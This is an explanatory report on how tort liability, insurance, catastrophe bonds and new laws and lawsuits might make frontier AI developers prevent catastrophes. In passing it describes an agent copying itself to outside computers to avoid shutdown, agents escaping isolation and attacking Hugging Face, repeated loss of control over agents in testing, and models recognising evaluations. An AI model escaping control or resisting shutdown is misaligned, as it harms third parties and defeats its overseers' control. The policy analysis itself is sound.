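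Several companies may have contributed to the harm, for instance if one trained the model, another adapted it and a third sold the result. Weil explained in AXRP's podcast episode *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* that the victim could sue all three. In most states, the victim can collect the full sum from any liable company, which then has to recover the others' shares from them. In some states, each company pays only its own share, so the victim loses the share of any company that is bankrupt.

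Lawsuits may also fail when a third party misuses a model. If a terrorist uses a model to make a weapon, the developer can argue that the terrorist's crime breaks the chain of causation between its own carelessness and the deaths. US courts tend to accept this argument only if the developer could not have foreseen the misuse. Developers will find that hard to claim about biological weapons, since they test their models for this danger and publish warnings about it. Van der Merwe and colleagues still expect states to disagree, as they have over whether gun makers must pay for mass shootings. Some courts have protected gun makers even where the misuse was foreseeable, partly because they thought such liability would be bad for society.

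### Liability without fault

Product liability covers harm from defective products. It is sometimes described as strict liability, which is a duty to pay for harm even if reasonable care was taken, but in many states a claim about bad design looks a lot like negligence. Courts have also mostly declined to treat software as a product unless it is part of a physical object. The parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who killed himself, are testing whether a chatbot counts as a product. According to MLex's *California litigation over chatbot safety*, their suit against OpenAI alleges both strict liability and negligence, for defective design and failure to warn. Even if they win on strict liability, the ruling might not apply to accidents with internal prototypes, because a developer that never sells a model has arguably not supplied a product.

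A different kind of strict liability applies to abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a town or keeping wild animals. Courts consider how large the danger is, how much of it remains when everyone is careful, how common the activity is and how valuable it is to society. Training frontier models fits this description quite well, because only a few companies do it and they say they cannot remove all the danger. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that courts are reluctant to recognize new abnormally dangerous activities, and that they usually don't apply the rule to a dangerous object once its maker has sold it. A developer might therefore face this kind of strict liability for an agent that escapes from its laboratory, but not for the same agent when a customer is using it. The rule also concerns physical harm, so it may not cover data theft.

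Strict liability matters most when a developer is deciding whether to build or release a system at all. Suppose a developer has taken every reasonable precaution, but its new model still has a 1 percent chance of doing $10 billion of harm to strangers, or $100 million on average. Waiting a year for safety tools that would remove the danger would reduce its profit by $60 million. Under negligence, the developer releases the model now, because it will not have to pay for an accident that reasonable care could not prevent. It waits under strict liability, because the $100 million it would pay in damages on average is more than the profit it would lose.

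Strict liability can also make developers too cautious, because it makes them pay for harm to outsiders without rewarding them for the good they do outsiders. If a model helps biologists find drugs, for example, most of the benefit will go to patients, who pay the developer nothing. Strict liability could therefore delay a model that is worth releasing. Van der Merwe and colleagues think negligence is less likely to cause this problem, and leave open what mix of the two would be best. The argument for strict liability is stronger for the most dangerous systems, where the possible harm to outsiders is larger than any benefit they could lose from a few months' delay.

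### When the harm is larger than the company

Even perfect liability rules would not solve the judgment-proof problem. Suppose a developer worth $800 billion could cause $5 trillion of harm. A precaution that makes this one percentage point less likely is worth $50 billion to society but at most $8 billion to the company, which cannot lose more than $800 billion.

The cap doesn't discourage cheap precautions. A developer looking after its own money will still pay $1 billion for better security, since that is less than $8 billion. But it will not delay a model for six months if that costs $20 billion. Once a disaster is large enough to bankrupt the developer, the cap also removes its financial reason to limit the damage. Cutting the harm from $5 trillion to $2 trillion would save other people $3 trillion but save the developer nothing.

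Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, is less worried about the largest developers. Trout, who works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, asks whether developers could pay $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon easily could, since each had net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Most AI startups probably could not. In mid-2025, Trout thought Anthropic, then worth about $60 billion, might manage it by raising more money, and was unsure about OpenAI. Both are worth far more now, and Anthropic's share sale alone raised four times Trout's $20 billion figure.

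Weil considers much larger disasters. He told AXRP that existing insurance policies tend to stop at around $10 billion, but in his main paper he puts the limit of what could be insured at $1 trillion. Harms above that limit include a million deaths, which would bankrupt any developer, and human extinction, after which nobody could sue. For comparison, Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, cites Hurricane Katrina, which cost about $125 billion, and the coronavirus pandemic, which cost the United States $16 trillion by one estimate.

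The table gives the value of making each disaster one percentage point less likely, assuming that courts would award full damages.

| Size of the harm | Value to society | Value to a company worth $800 billion | Value to a company worth $10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion (Trout's test) | $0.2 billion | $0.2 billion | $0.1 billion |
| $125 billion (Hurricane Katrina) | $1.25 billion | $1.25 billion | $0.1 billion |
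| $1 trillion (Weil's limit for insurance) | $10 billion | $8 billion | $0.1 billion |
| $5 trillion | $50 billion | $8 billion | $0.1 billion |
| $16 trillion (the pandemic) | $160 billion | $8 billion | $0.1 billion |

Trout and Weil can therefore both be right. The largest developers have enough at stake to take a disaster like Katrina seriously, but only a twentieth of the right incentive to prevent one like the pandemic. Small developers have too little incentive even in Trout's case. Trout also thinks that competition for market share and founders' overconfidence distort large developers' decisions more than judgment-proofness does. That seems likely for a $20 billion accident, where judgment-proofness hardly affects them, but less plausible for a $16 trillion one.

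Market value also overstates what victims could collect. An AI company's price depends on future profits, and Trout notes that the main assets of the startups are ideas and staff, who can leave. A company worth $800 billion before a disaster might have only a small fraction of that left to pay victims. This is worse for compensation than for deterrence, because the owners lose their $800 billion whether it goes to the victims or disappears.

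### Charging for the disaster that did not happen

If courts cannot collect damages after a catastrophe, they could try to collect them earlier. Weil wants strict liability for smaller accidents, where the victims can still sue and the developer can still pay. On top of compensation, the developer would pay punitive damages, an extra sum meant to discourage the conduct, to cover the risk it also created of a much larger disaster that it happened to avoid.

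Suppose that releasing a model creates a 0.01 percent chance of $100 trillion in harm that no court could compensate, or $10 billion of harm on average. Suppose the release also has a 10 percent chance of leading to a smaller accident that does reach court. The court should then add $10 billion divided by 0.1, or $100 billion, to the award in that smaller case. Before the release, the developer faces a 10 percent chance of paying this $100 billion, which averages $10 billion and equals the average harm it would otherwise have imposed on others without paying. It therefore has a reason to spend up to $10 billion on removing the risk.

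Only some accidents should lead to punitive damages. Preventing a chatbot from libeling a politician would do little to reduce the risk of extinction. But suppose an agent copies itself to an outside company's computers to avoid being shut down, and does $5 million of damage there. Measures that would have prevented this would probably also make an AI takeover less likely. Weil would put most of the punitive damages on cases like this.

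Somebody has to estimate the 0.01 percent, and the award depends heavily on it. On AXRP, Weil gave the example of a system that might kill a million people (a chance of 1 in 10,000) or wipe out humanity (1 in a million). At $10 million a life, roughly the figure US agencies use, the first risk adds $1 billion to the average harm and the second adds $80 billion, even if we count only people alive today. Expert witnesses may disagree about these chances, and no data can settle which of them is right. If one persuades the jury that the chance of extinction is 1 in 10 million, the total falls from $81 billion to $9 billion.

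Weil replies that juries already put numbers on things like pain and suffering, and that their estimates need not be accurate. Deterrence depends on the award a developer expects, so high and low guesses cancel out as long as juries are not biased in one direction. He also thinks their task is easier than it sounds, because they must decide what the developer should have believed about this particular system, and the way it failed is some evidence of that.

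This is a good reply for moderate sums, but the judgment-proof problem weakens it for large ones. Suppose the right award is $800 billion, and half of juries award nothing and half award $1.6 trillion. The average award is correct, but a company worth $800 billion cannot pay more than that, so it expects to pay only $400 billion, half of what it should.

The scheme also works less well when the smaller accidents are rare. If they follow a release only 1 percent of the time, the extra award in the first example would have to be $1 trillion, which would bankrupt most developers. Replying to readers of his summary, Weil acknowledged that liability would work badly if such accidents were rare, or if the people running AI companies expected them to be. He also accepts that developers might learn to prevent the small accidents without doing much to prevent the catastrophe. He proposes awarding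 less when preventing the small accident would do little to prevent the large one, but juries would have to estimate that too.

Some evidence suggests that warning shots are common. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* against OpenAI, filed in November 2026, alleges that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If near misses happen this often, each award can be much smaller. But most of these incidents probably didn't harm anyone enough to justify a lawsuit. Victims also cannot sue over accidents they don't know about, and the complaint alleges that OpenAI had made only 27 of the incidents public, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

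The proposal would require major changes to US law. Courts can apply strict liability to AI without new legislation by treating it as abnormally dangerous. Punitive damages are harder, because they require malice or recklessness and no court has based them on harm that did not occur. The Constitution also limits how far they can exceed compensation. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be acceptable. Adding $100 billion in punitive damages to $5 million in compensation would be 20,000 times the compensation. Weil thinks courts have the power to make the changes he wants, but that legislatures are more likely to make them. A statute would give companies fair warning, which was one of the Court's concerns, but it could not remove the constitutional limit. That limit may be the most serious obstacle to the proposal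 in the United States.

Lawsuits are slow, too. Van der Merwe and colleagues say that a tort claim can take years or decades to reach a final judgment, and that most claims settle before they create new law. If AI progresses very quickly, the first important ruling could come too late to affect anyone's decisions. Weil proposes that legislatures announce the rule in advance, so that developers can respond to it before courts decide any cases.

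Everything so far assumes that developers estimate the risk correctly. Suppose five developers study a model that has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster, and their honest estimates range from 0.1 to 3 percent. The developer that believes 0.1 percent will be the least worried about damages and the first to release. Van der Merwe and colleagues call this a winner's curse and see it as a strong reason for regulations that apply regardless of what a company believes. They would probably choose regulation over tort law if they had to pick one. Weil would require developers to buy insurance, so that a more cautious company also has to approve the risk. Weil puts more weight on liability because officials do not yet know which precautions would make these systems safe, and developers are better placed to find out.

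### Making rivals pay the rest

Friedman, then a law student at the University of Pennsylvania, proposes shared residual liability. If a frontier developer causes a catastrophe and cannot pay all the damages, the other frontier developers pay the rest, in proportion to how risky each one is. US states already have a similar arrangement for insurance companies. When one fails, the surviving companies help pay its claims.

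In the earlier example, a developer worth $800 billion could cause $5 trillion of harm. If its four rivals could pay another $3 trillion between them, victims would receive $3.8 trillion instead of $0.8 trillion, but $1.2 trillion would still be unpaid. Discussing a related rule with readers of his summary, Weil estimated that adding defendants raises the largest collectable award by less than a factor of ten.

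The scheme doesn't change the responsible company's incentive. A precaution that makes the disaster one percentage point less likely is still worth at most $8 billion to the company, so it will refuse to spend $20 billion on it. But the same precaution now saves its rivals $30 billion on average, so they have a reason to demand it or pay for it. Friedman expects developers to respond by sharing safety tools, agreeing on common practices and submitting to outside audits. At present a developer gains little from giving away a good safety tool, but under shared liability every rival that used it would reduce the developer's own bill.

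Mutual monitoring would face a collective action problem of its own. If the four rivals are the same size, each saves $7.5 billion from the precaution, so none would pay $20 billion for it alone and each would prefer the others to pay. They would also need access to a competitor's laboratory, where its most valuable secrets are. These problems might be solvable with only five companies, since small groups can negotiate more easily than large ones. Friedman points to large US law firms, which compete fiercely but have set up joint insurance pools. However, a law firm's worst mistake would cause far smaller losses than an AI catastrophe.

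Friedman suggests that the law measure riskiness with a formula based on factors such as computing power, model size and revenue from AI. These are easy to check, but they mostly measure how big a developer is. A large developer that became twice as careful would still owe the same share of a rival's damages. To reward care, the formula would have to include a measure of it, which would be much harder to check.

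The usual objection to spreading losses is moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else will bear the loss. Friedman's main answer is that rivals should pay only after the responsible company has spent everything it has, so its owners lose as much as they do under present law. He would consider exceptions, for example to save a developer close to a safety breakthrough. That exception would be easy to abuse, since any failing developer could claim to be close to one.

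The other danger is collusion, because companies that meet to discuss safety can also discuss prices. They would also have a reason to keep newcomers out, since a newcomer's accident could cost each of them billions of dollars, and it would be hard to tell a necessary safety standard from one designed to exclude a competitor. Shared liability would probably produce some monitoring and some collusion. Friedman thinks genuine safety agreements would probably be legal under competition law, but suggests that the statute could exempt them to remove doubt. A regulator could reduce the risk of collusion by limiting the exemption to safety matters and making the agreements public.

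### What legislatures and courts are doing

Experts had modest expectations of the law even before the incidents of 2026. In *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) asked 24 US experts to assess 11 kinds of measure. The experts doubted that most were desirable or feasible, and grew more doubtful about feasibility over the three rounds of questions. They preferred voluntary safety standards and incentives to find and disclose risks, and ranked mandatory audits and mandatory standards among the least promising. RAND questioned them in January and February 2025, so their pessimism about Congress may be out of date.

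Congress took much more interest in liability in the autumn of 2026. In September, senators discussed a "duty of care" under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy then introduced a bill to make developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Criminal liability could help with the judgment-proof problem if it reached individual managers, because the threat of prison does not depend on a company's wealth. But Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) noted that Hawley's position conflicted with the views of the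 White House and much of his party.

House Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft CLAIM Act on 7 October. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that it would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. This would help those in Hugging Face's position, but it would not by itself enable a company to pay for a $5 trillion disaster.

The European Union has moved away from a special liability law for AI. In 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a proven fault had caused the harm. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Axel Voss, who led the European Parliament's work on the directive, objected, and a study for the Parliament's legal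 affairs committee later that year recommended strict liability for high-risk AI. The EU has kept a revised Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026. Only individuals can claim compensation under it, so a company could not use it if an AI agent attacked its systems.

California sued OpenAI under existing law on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack, which the California Attorney General calls "entirely foreseeable". The state relies on its unfair competition law and on public nuisance, a doctrine about interference with rights that the community shares. It wants a court to order changes at OpenAI and make the company give up any profits from the conduct. OpenAI responded that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues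 OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

California is also seeking $2,500 from each of two OpenAI entities for every violation of the unfair competition law. If a court counted each of the roughly 700 attacking agents as one violation, the total would be $3.5 million, which is trivial for a company worth over $1 trillion. If it instead found that OpenAI had misled ten million users and counted each one, the total would be $50 billion. The court orders and the surrender of profits may therefore matter more than the penalty.

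The most ambitious case began four days earlier, when Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. The groups want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). Their legal grounds are again unfair competition and public nuisance. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the practices the groups call unlawful include building AI that improves itself and developing superintelligence.

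The suit avoids several of the problems with damages. A court order to stop would take effect before the harm, so it does not matter whether the companies could pay for a catastrophe or whether anyone would be left to sue. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes a statement in Anthropic's prospectus that the harm from an AI catastrophe might be more than the whole insurance industry could cover. The nonprofits are also asking that the companies not build the system, which is the one precaution that negligence law does not recognise.

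Lawsuits under California's unfair competition law still seem unlikely to halt AI research completely. Private plaintiffs must show that they have lost money or property, and fear of future extinction does not qualify. A judge would also have to rule a whole line of research unlawful when Congress has chosen not to ban it. The executives' warnings help show that the danger is foreseeable, but that alone does not make the research illegal.

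A court might be more willing to grant a narrower request. Florida sued OpenAI in June, and in September it asked the judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that after this request, OpenAI said it had paused training of its most capable models and would not resume until it had more safeguards. OpenAI had already paused some training over the Hugging Face attack, so the lawsuit may have had little to do with the pause. As of mid-November, the judge had not ruled on Florida's request.

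## Can insurers price the risk and make developers reduce it?

Trout cites estimates that liability insurers pay 90 percent of the money that tort victims receive. Most companies therefore experience the threat of lawsuits as an insurance premium, which they pay every year whether or not anything goes wrong. This could make liability work better for AI, because managers who think a disaster is unlikely may ignore the damages they would owe after one, but they cannot ignore a premium that is due now. The premium is also set by an outside insurer, which loses money if the managers are wrong.

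### How an insurer can act as a regulator

An insurer's control begins with underwriting, when the insurer decides whether to cover a company, for how much and at what price. An insurer considering a frontier developer might ask who can copy its models and how it isolates agents during tests. If the insurer dislikes the answers, it can refuse cover or attach conditions. Some cyber insurers require multi-factor authentication, which makes staff prove their identity in more than one way. Trout suggests that AI insurers could require defences against prompt injection, in which outside text overrides a model's instructions.

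Once insurers have sold a policy, they gain from preventing accidents because they pay out less in claims, even though the danger is why people buy insurance. They can inspect the insured company, raise its premium at renewal, and refuse to pay a claim if it broke the policy's terms. Some insurers also fund research. American car insurers pay for an institute that rates how well vehicles protect people in crashes, and they lobbied for compulsory airbags.

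Suppose a startup worth $500 million has a 2 percent chance each year of causing a $2 billion accident, and a precaution costing $12 million a year would halve that chance. Without insurance, the startup can lose at most $500 million. The precaution therefore saves it an average of 1 percent of that, or $5 million a year, so it will skip the precaution. Now suppose the law makes the startup buy $2 billion of cover. If we ignore the insurer's costs and profit, the premium is $40 million a year without the precaution and $20 million with it. The precaution now saves $20 million a year, so the startup pays for it.

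This only works if the insurer can tell whether the startup has taken the precaution. If it can't, the premium is the same either way and the precaution saves the startup nothing. Insurance then makes matters worse, because the startup had $5 million of its own at stake before it was insured. This problem is called moral hazard. Insurers often respond with a deductible, the part of a loss that the policyholder pays. But a $100 million deductible would make the precaution worth only $1 million a year to the startup, so deductibles give little incentive to prevent rare disasters.

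Insurers can also save money without making anyone safer. Trout cites work by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who found that cyber insurers sometimes hire lawyers who hide damaging information about their clients. But one US study found that drivers who let insurers monitor them in return for a possible discount became 30 percent safer. However, a car insurer can measure hard braking, and nobody has an equally good measure of how carefully a company trains an AI model.

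### What insurance did for nuclear safety

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposed borrowing from the US system for insuring nuclear power. American utilities had largely refused to build nuclear plants because they could not buy affordable insurance. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 made plant operators carry insurance, concentrated liability for accidents on them, and promised government money for losses beyond the insurance. Insurers pooled funds to provide this cover through American Nuclear Insurers (ANI). In 1975, Congress required all the country's operators to contribute if an accident at one plant costs more than its operator's policy will pay. The law also caps the total liability.

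Trout's version for AI would apply to "Critical AI Occurrences", meaning events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have. The developer would be strictly liable, and nobody else would be liable. Insurers could then put all their money behind one policy instead of holding some back in case the same accident led to claims against suppliers and customers. Liability would be capped to keep premiums affordable. Trout wanted the cap well above what developers could pay, but thought raising it much beyond $200 billion would probably make them scale back their work rather than take more care.

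The $200 billion figure is out of date. OpenAI and Anthropic are now each worth more than $1 trillion, so a $200 billion cap would reduce the amount they could lose. A cap that was meant not to weaken deterrence would have become a large subsidy within two years. If legislators want a cap, they should probably tie it to the developer's value.

ANI does much of what the theory says an insurer should do. It employs nuclear engineers who inspect the plants it insures, and it adds a surcharge to the premiums of plants that do badly. Trout reports that these surcharges match the findings of the government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, fairly well. In 1981, researchers worked out from premiums that insurers expected serious damage to a reactor core about once in 400 years of operation. A government-commissioned report from 1975 had estimated once in 20,000 years. A 1992 study found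 that the insurers' estimate was more accurate. The insurers had the advantage of later evidence, since the 1981 study came two years after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, but that alone is unlikely to explain a fiftyfold difference.

However, ANI was already insuring operators at the time of the Three Mile Island accident. Its inspections may have prevented other accidents, but nobody can say how many. The most admired part of the system came afterwards, when the operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects and grades plants and spreads good practice. INPO isn't an insurer, but its inspections affect the premiums at Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual (an insurance company owned by its policyholders) that the operators also set up. An operator must belong to INPO to buy the mutual's policies.

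INPO relies mostly on peer pressure, but the regulator backs it and can revoke a plant's licence. When one utility's managers ignored INPO's warnings, INPO shared the warnings with the company's board and the regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. An insurer can make a bad plant more expensive to run, but only the regulator could close it. INPO, the mutual and a regulatory backlash all followed the same accident, so it is hard to say how much of the later improvement came from insurance. Trout does not claim that insurance can replace regulation.

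This history also counts against the proposal to make frontier developers share the cost of each other's disasters. American nuclear operators became liable for a share of each other's disasters in 1975, but the possibility of a future bill seems to have changed little. Trout notes that they created no effective body to police themselves until after they had seen the Three Mile Island accident and started paying premiums in advance.

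### When Trout expects it to work

In the December 2025 paper, Trout asks whether companies have poor incentives that insurance could correct, and then whether insurers would be able and willing to correct them. The table applies the main conditions to frontier AI.

| Condition | Frontier AI |
|---|---|
| Companies do too little to prevent rare accidents that harm outsiders | Met: developers race for market share, and founders tend to be overconfident |
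| There are a few large policyholders with good information | Met |
| Policies are so large that the insurer cannot just wait for accidents and learn from them | Not met: current policies are small |
| Liability is clear, stable and preferably strict | Not met: there are few rulings, and most claims require fault |
| The insurer knows which dangers to look for | Partly met: some are familiar, but the technology changes quickly |
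| The harm comes from accidents, not deliberate attacks | Partly met: criminals can misuse models |
| The insurer specialises in the industry, and ideally its policyholders own it | Not met for catastrophes |
| Insurers do not compete much | Not met for small risks, and catastrophe cover barely exists |

Trout includes the condition about competition because an insurer that pays for safety research loses some of the benefit if a rival can then offer the insurer's safer customers a lower price. Competing insurers may also charge too little to win business. A single insurer avoids both problems but creates another if developers are liable only when they are at fault. Courts judge a company partly by what the rest of its industry does, so an insurer that covers every developer can save money by keeping the whole industry's standards low. This is one reason to prefer strict liability.

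Frontier AI therefore needs this kind of regulation but is not fully ready for it, and Trout does not expect the market to provide it unaided. The paper proposes that governments require a few frontier developers to buy at least $2 billion of cover for catastrophes. The policies could not exclude attacks on infrastructure or harm from biological weapons. Developers could not use a captive, an insurer owned by the business it covers, because it would have little reason to disagree with its owner. Governments would encourage developers to form a mutual, and would threaten to make insurers create a pool like ANI if the developers did not.

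At an annual premium of 10 percent, $2 billion of cover would cost $200 million. Anthropic raised about 400 times that in its share sale, so the largest developers could easily pay, and the expense would hardly affect them. A company worth $1 trillion already stands to lose the whole $2 billion if a court holds it liable, so insurance gives it no further financial reason to be careful. The benefit would have to come from inspections, shared research and a second opinion on the danger. Trout's argument relies mainly on these benefits, and they seem real, but a licensing authority could provide some of them too. Trout's employer sells AI insurance, though it did not fund the paper.

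### What insurers cover and exclude

Insurers spent much of 2026 withdrawing AI cover from ordinary businesses. In January, the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for the US industry, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm "arising out of" generative AI from general liability policies. The broadest clause excludes injuries, property damage and wrongs such as libel (Jergler 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*). By July, more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use the clauses, though nobody yet knew how widely they would apply them. In August, there were 2,369 records of such exclusions in force (Rosanes 2026, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*). The law firm Lathrop GPM reports that some insurers go further and exclude any claim that involves using or developing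 AI.

Many other policies don't mention AI. Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, describes this omission as a source of future disputes. In the meantime, it may help policyholders, since courts usually read an unclear policy in the customer's favour. Some insurers, including Munich Re, Chubb and startups such as Armilla and Testudo, sell policies specifically for AI. Trout found that, as of late 2025, these policies covered only small and medium-sized accidents affecting customers. Companies that can't get cover may ask AI developers to promise to pay for any losses, which would shift some of the risk back to the developers.

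Frontier developers have some insurance, but not much for their size. Insurance Journal (2025) repeated a Financial Times report that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, though another person familiar with the policy said the figure was much lower. Kevin Kalinich, who leads cyber risk work at the insurance broker Aon, said the market did not have "enough capacity" for companies that provide models. PYMNTS adds that OpenAI had discussed setting up a captive, the arrangement Trout wants to forbid.

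Anthropic's prospectus gives more recent evidence. According to *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026), insurance did not cover all of the company's $1.5 billion settlement with copyright holders. Anthropic has also promised some other parties unlimited compensation for certain losses. If a copyright settlement can exceed a leading developer's insurance, the losses from a serious cyberattack certainly could.

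### Why insurers hold back

Insurers usually base prices on past losses, but there has never been an AI catastrophe. They can sometimes manage with few past cases, as ANI did. Cyber insurers also stayed profitable in 2017, when the NotPetya attack cost them about $3 billion, partly because their policies limited what they would pay. But insurers do badly when they have not thought of a danger. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, most US commercial policies included terrorism at no extra charge. The attacks cost insurers $32.5 billion, and the price Chicago's O'Hare Airport paid for each dollar of cover then rose more than 275-fold. Trout concludes that insurers can handle a risk they recognise but cannot measure, so a systematic search for new dangers would be especially valuable. With AI, that search would never end, because each new model may have abilities the last one lacked.

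Many policyholders could also suffer losses at once. Suppose an insurer sells $10 million of cover to each of 1,000 companies, and each has a 1 percent chance of claiming the full amount in any year. If the claims are independent, the insurer pays about $100 million a year and very rarely more than $200 million. Now suppose all 1,000 companies use the same AI model, and the only danger is that it fails everywhere at once. The average cost is still $100 million a year, but the insurer pays $10 billion in, on average, one year in 100 and nothing in the others. It has to keep far more money in reserve, and must charge for doing so.

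Developers may not want the insurance either. A startup that could not pay for a disaster has little reason to insure against one, and an overconfident founder will think the premium is too high. If insurance is voluntary, the most careless developers stay out, and they are the ones an insurer could do most to improve. Compulsory insurance would solve this, but it could stop AI development completely if no insurer offered the required cover. Some people who worry about catastrophe would welcome that, but Trout regards it as a failure. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, also wants government help for the insurance market, mainly so that businesses will adopt AI faster. A policy that achieved this would not necessarily make frontier models safer.

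### Selling the risk to investors

Investors might provide some of the money that insurers will not. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds for AI, like those that already cover hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors would put money into a separate company, which would keep it in safe assets, and the developer would pay them a yearly fee called a coupon. The investors would get their money back if no disaster of the agreed kind happened before the bond ended. Otherwise, some or all of it would go towards the damage. Because the money would already be set aside, victims would not depend on an insurer staying solvent.

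The proposal assumes that investors would lose an average of 2 percent of their money a year. Because the risk is so uncertain, they would want a coupon of 10 to 14 percent, which covers that loss plus four to six times as much again. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the total of $50 million would support roughly $350 million to $500 million of cover. AI Frontiers suggests the cover could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years.

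To encourage safety, each developer would pay a base rate plus a surcharge based on its score on a "Catastrophic Risk Index". Suppose the base rate is 10 percent of the cover and the surcharge is up to 4 percent. On $100 million of cover, the best-rated developer would pay $10 million a year and the worst-rated would pay $14 million. The $4 million difference might pay for a few more safety researchers, but no developer would delay a major model to save that much. Even with $1 billion of cover each, the difference would be only $40 million.

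The index would need someone to rate the developers. AI Frontiers suggests building on the work of METR, Apollo Research and Britain's AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute), which test models for dangerous behaviour, and of AVERI, a new institute for AI auditing. An industry consortium or standards body would combine their findings into one score. The proposal compares this to a credit rating, but before the 2008 financial crisis, rating agencies gave top ratings to many bad mortgage investments while being paid by the sellers. A rater that depends on developers for fees or access would face similar pressure. It would also have to judge models that can sometimes recognise when they are being tested.

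The bond also needs a rule for when investors lose their money. Paying only after a court awards damages would be accurate but could take years. Paying after a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining control of a certain amount of computing power without permission, would release the money quickly, but it is hard to choose events that reliably indicate a catastrophe. The bond could instead pay when losses across the industry pass a threshold, which avoids arguments about blame but gives each developer less reason to be careful. AI Frontiers suggests combining the methods, for example by setting the money aside after a measurable failure and paying it out after a court ruling.

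AI Frontiers hopes the bonds would make even human extinction less likely. They might do so indirectly, if precautions against smaller disasters also help prevent extinction. But the coupon would not reflect the risk of extinction itself, because investors could not escape that risk by putting their money elsewhere. Share prices might not reflect it for the same reason. A disaster that triggered the bonds might also lower AI share prices, so investors could demand a higher return for the risk of losing money on both at once, or protect themselves by betting against AI shares.

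### Which losses insurance can reach

Trout's conversations with insurers suggest that a few might cover a developer for several hundred million dollars, at a yearly premium of 6 to 10 percent of the sum insured. He expects nobody would sell a policy above about $500 million unless governments intervened. Commercial cover for one company stops at around $20 billion in any case. The whole US property and casualty industry has about $1.1 trillion to absorb all its losses, including those from fires, storms and car crashes.

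| Size of the loss | What insurance could do |
|---|---|
| Up to about $500 million | Cover it voluntarily, at a high price |
| $500 million to $20 billion | Cover it through a compulsory pool or a mutual |
| $20 billion to $1 trillion | Pay the first part, with government responsible for the rest |
| Over $1 trillion | Pay a small part at most |

Insurance is therefore most promising for accidents costing between about $500 million and $20 billion, which are large enough for insurers to take a close interest in prevention and small enough for them to cover. Below that range, customers and ordinary liability already give developers much of the incentive to prevent accidents. The range would include a cyberattack several times as costly to insurers as NotPetya, but not a disaster as costly as Hurricane Katrina.

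For larger losses, Trout suggests that governments could act as the insurer of last resort and charge developers a premium. If officials thought a model had a 0.1 percent chance each year of doing $1 trillion of damage, they would charge its developer $1 billion a year. They could also charge for the risk of extinction. No payout would be possible in that case, so the premium would be a tax on risk, which the government could spend on safety research. Such charges would give even the richest developers a reason to reduce the risk of damage they could never pay for. But officials would have to estimate the probability without any past cases, and developers could save billions of dollars by persuading them that it was lower.

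## How far do current and proposed AI laws constrain frontier developers?

Trout's proposed charge on the risk of disaster would demand far more of developers than the AI laws passed so far. Those laws mostly require a developer to write a plan for handling dangerous capabilities, follow it, and report serious incidents to the authorities. Several bills in the US Congress would let the government keep a model off the market or limit how fast developers make progress, but none had become law by early December 2026.

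### What each tool can interrupt

A developer trains a model, tests it, uses it internally and then releases it. Harm can begin at any of these stages, and each regulatory tool works at only some of them.

Disclosure rules require a developer to publish its safety framework or its test results. Publication can prevent a dangerous release only if somebody reads the documents, sees a problem and has the power to object. But a state that requires a developer to publish its framework can also fine the developer for breaking that framework.

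Incident reporting can alert a regulator to a small failure before a larger one happens. Some OpenAI staff noticed agents reaching the internet about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. If the law had required a report within 15 days, a regulator would have known about the problem roughly a month before the attack, though it might not have understood the problem any better than OpenAI did.

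An audit checks whether a company follows its framework. It could catch a developer that promises to isolate its agents but leaves them a route to the internet. Audits work less well against fast-moving dangers, because a developer can train and release a model between yearly audits.

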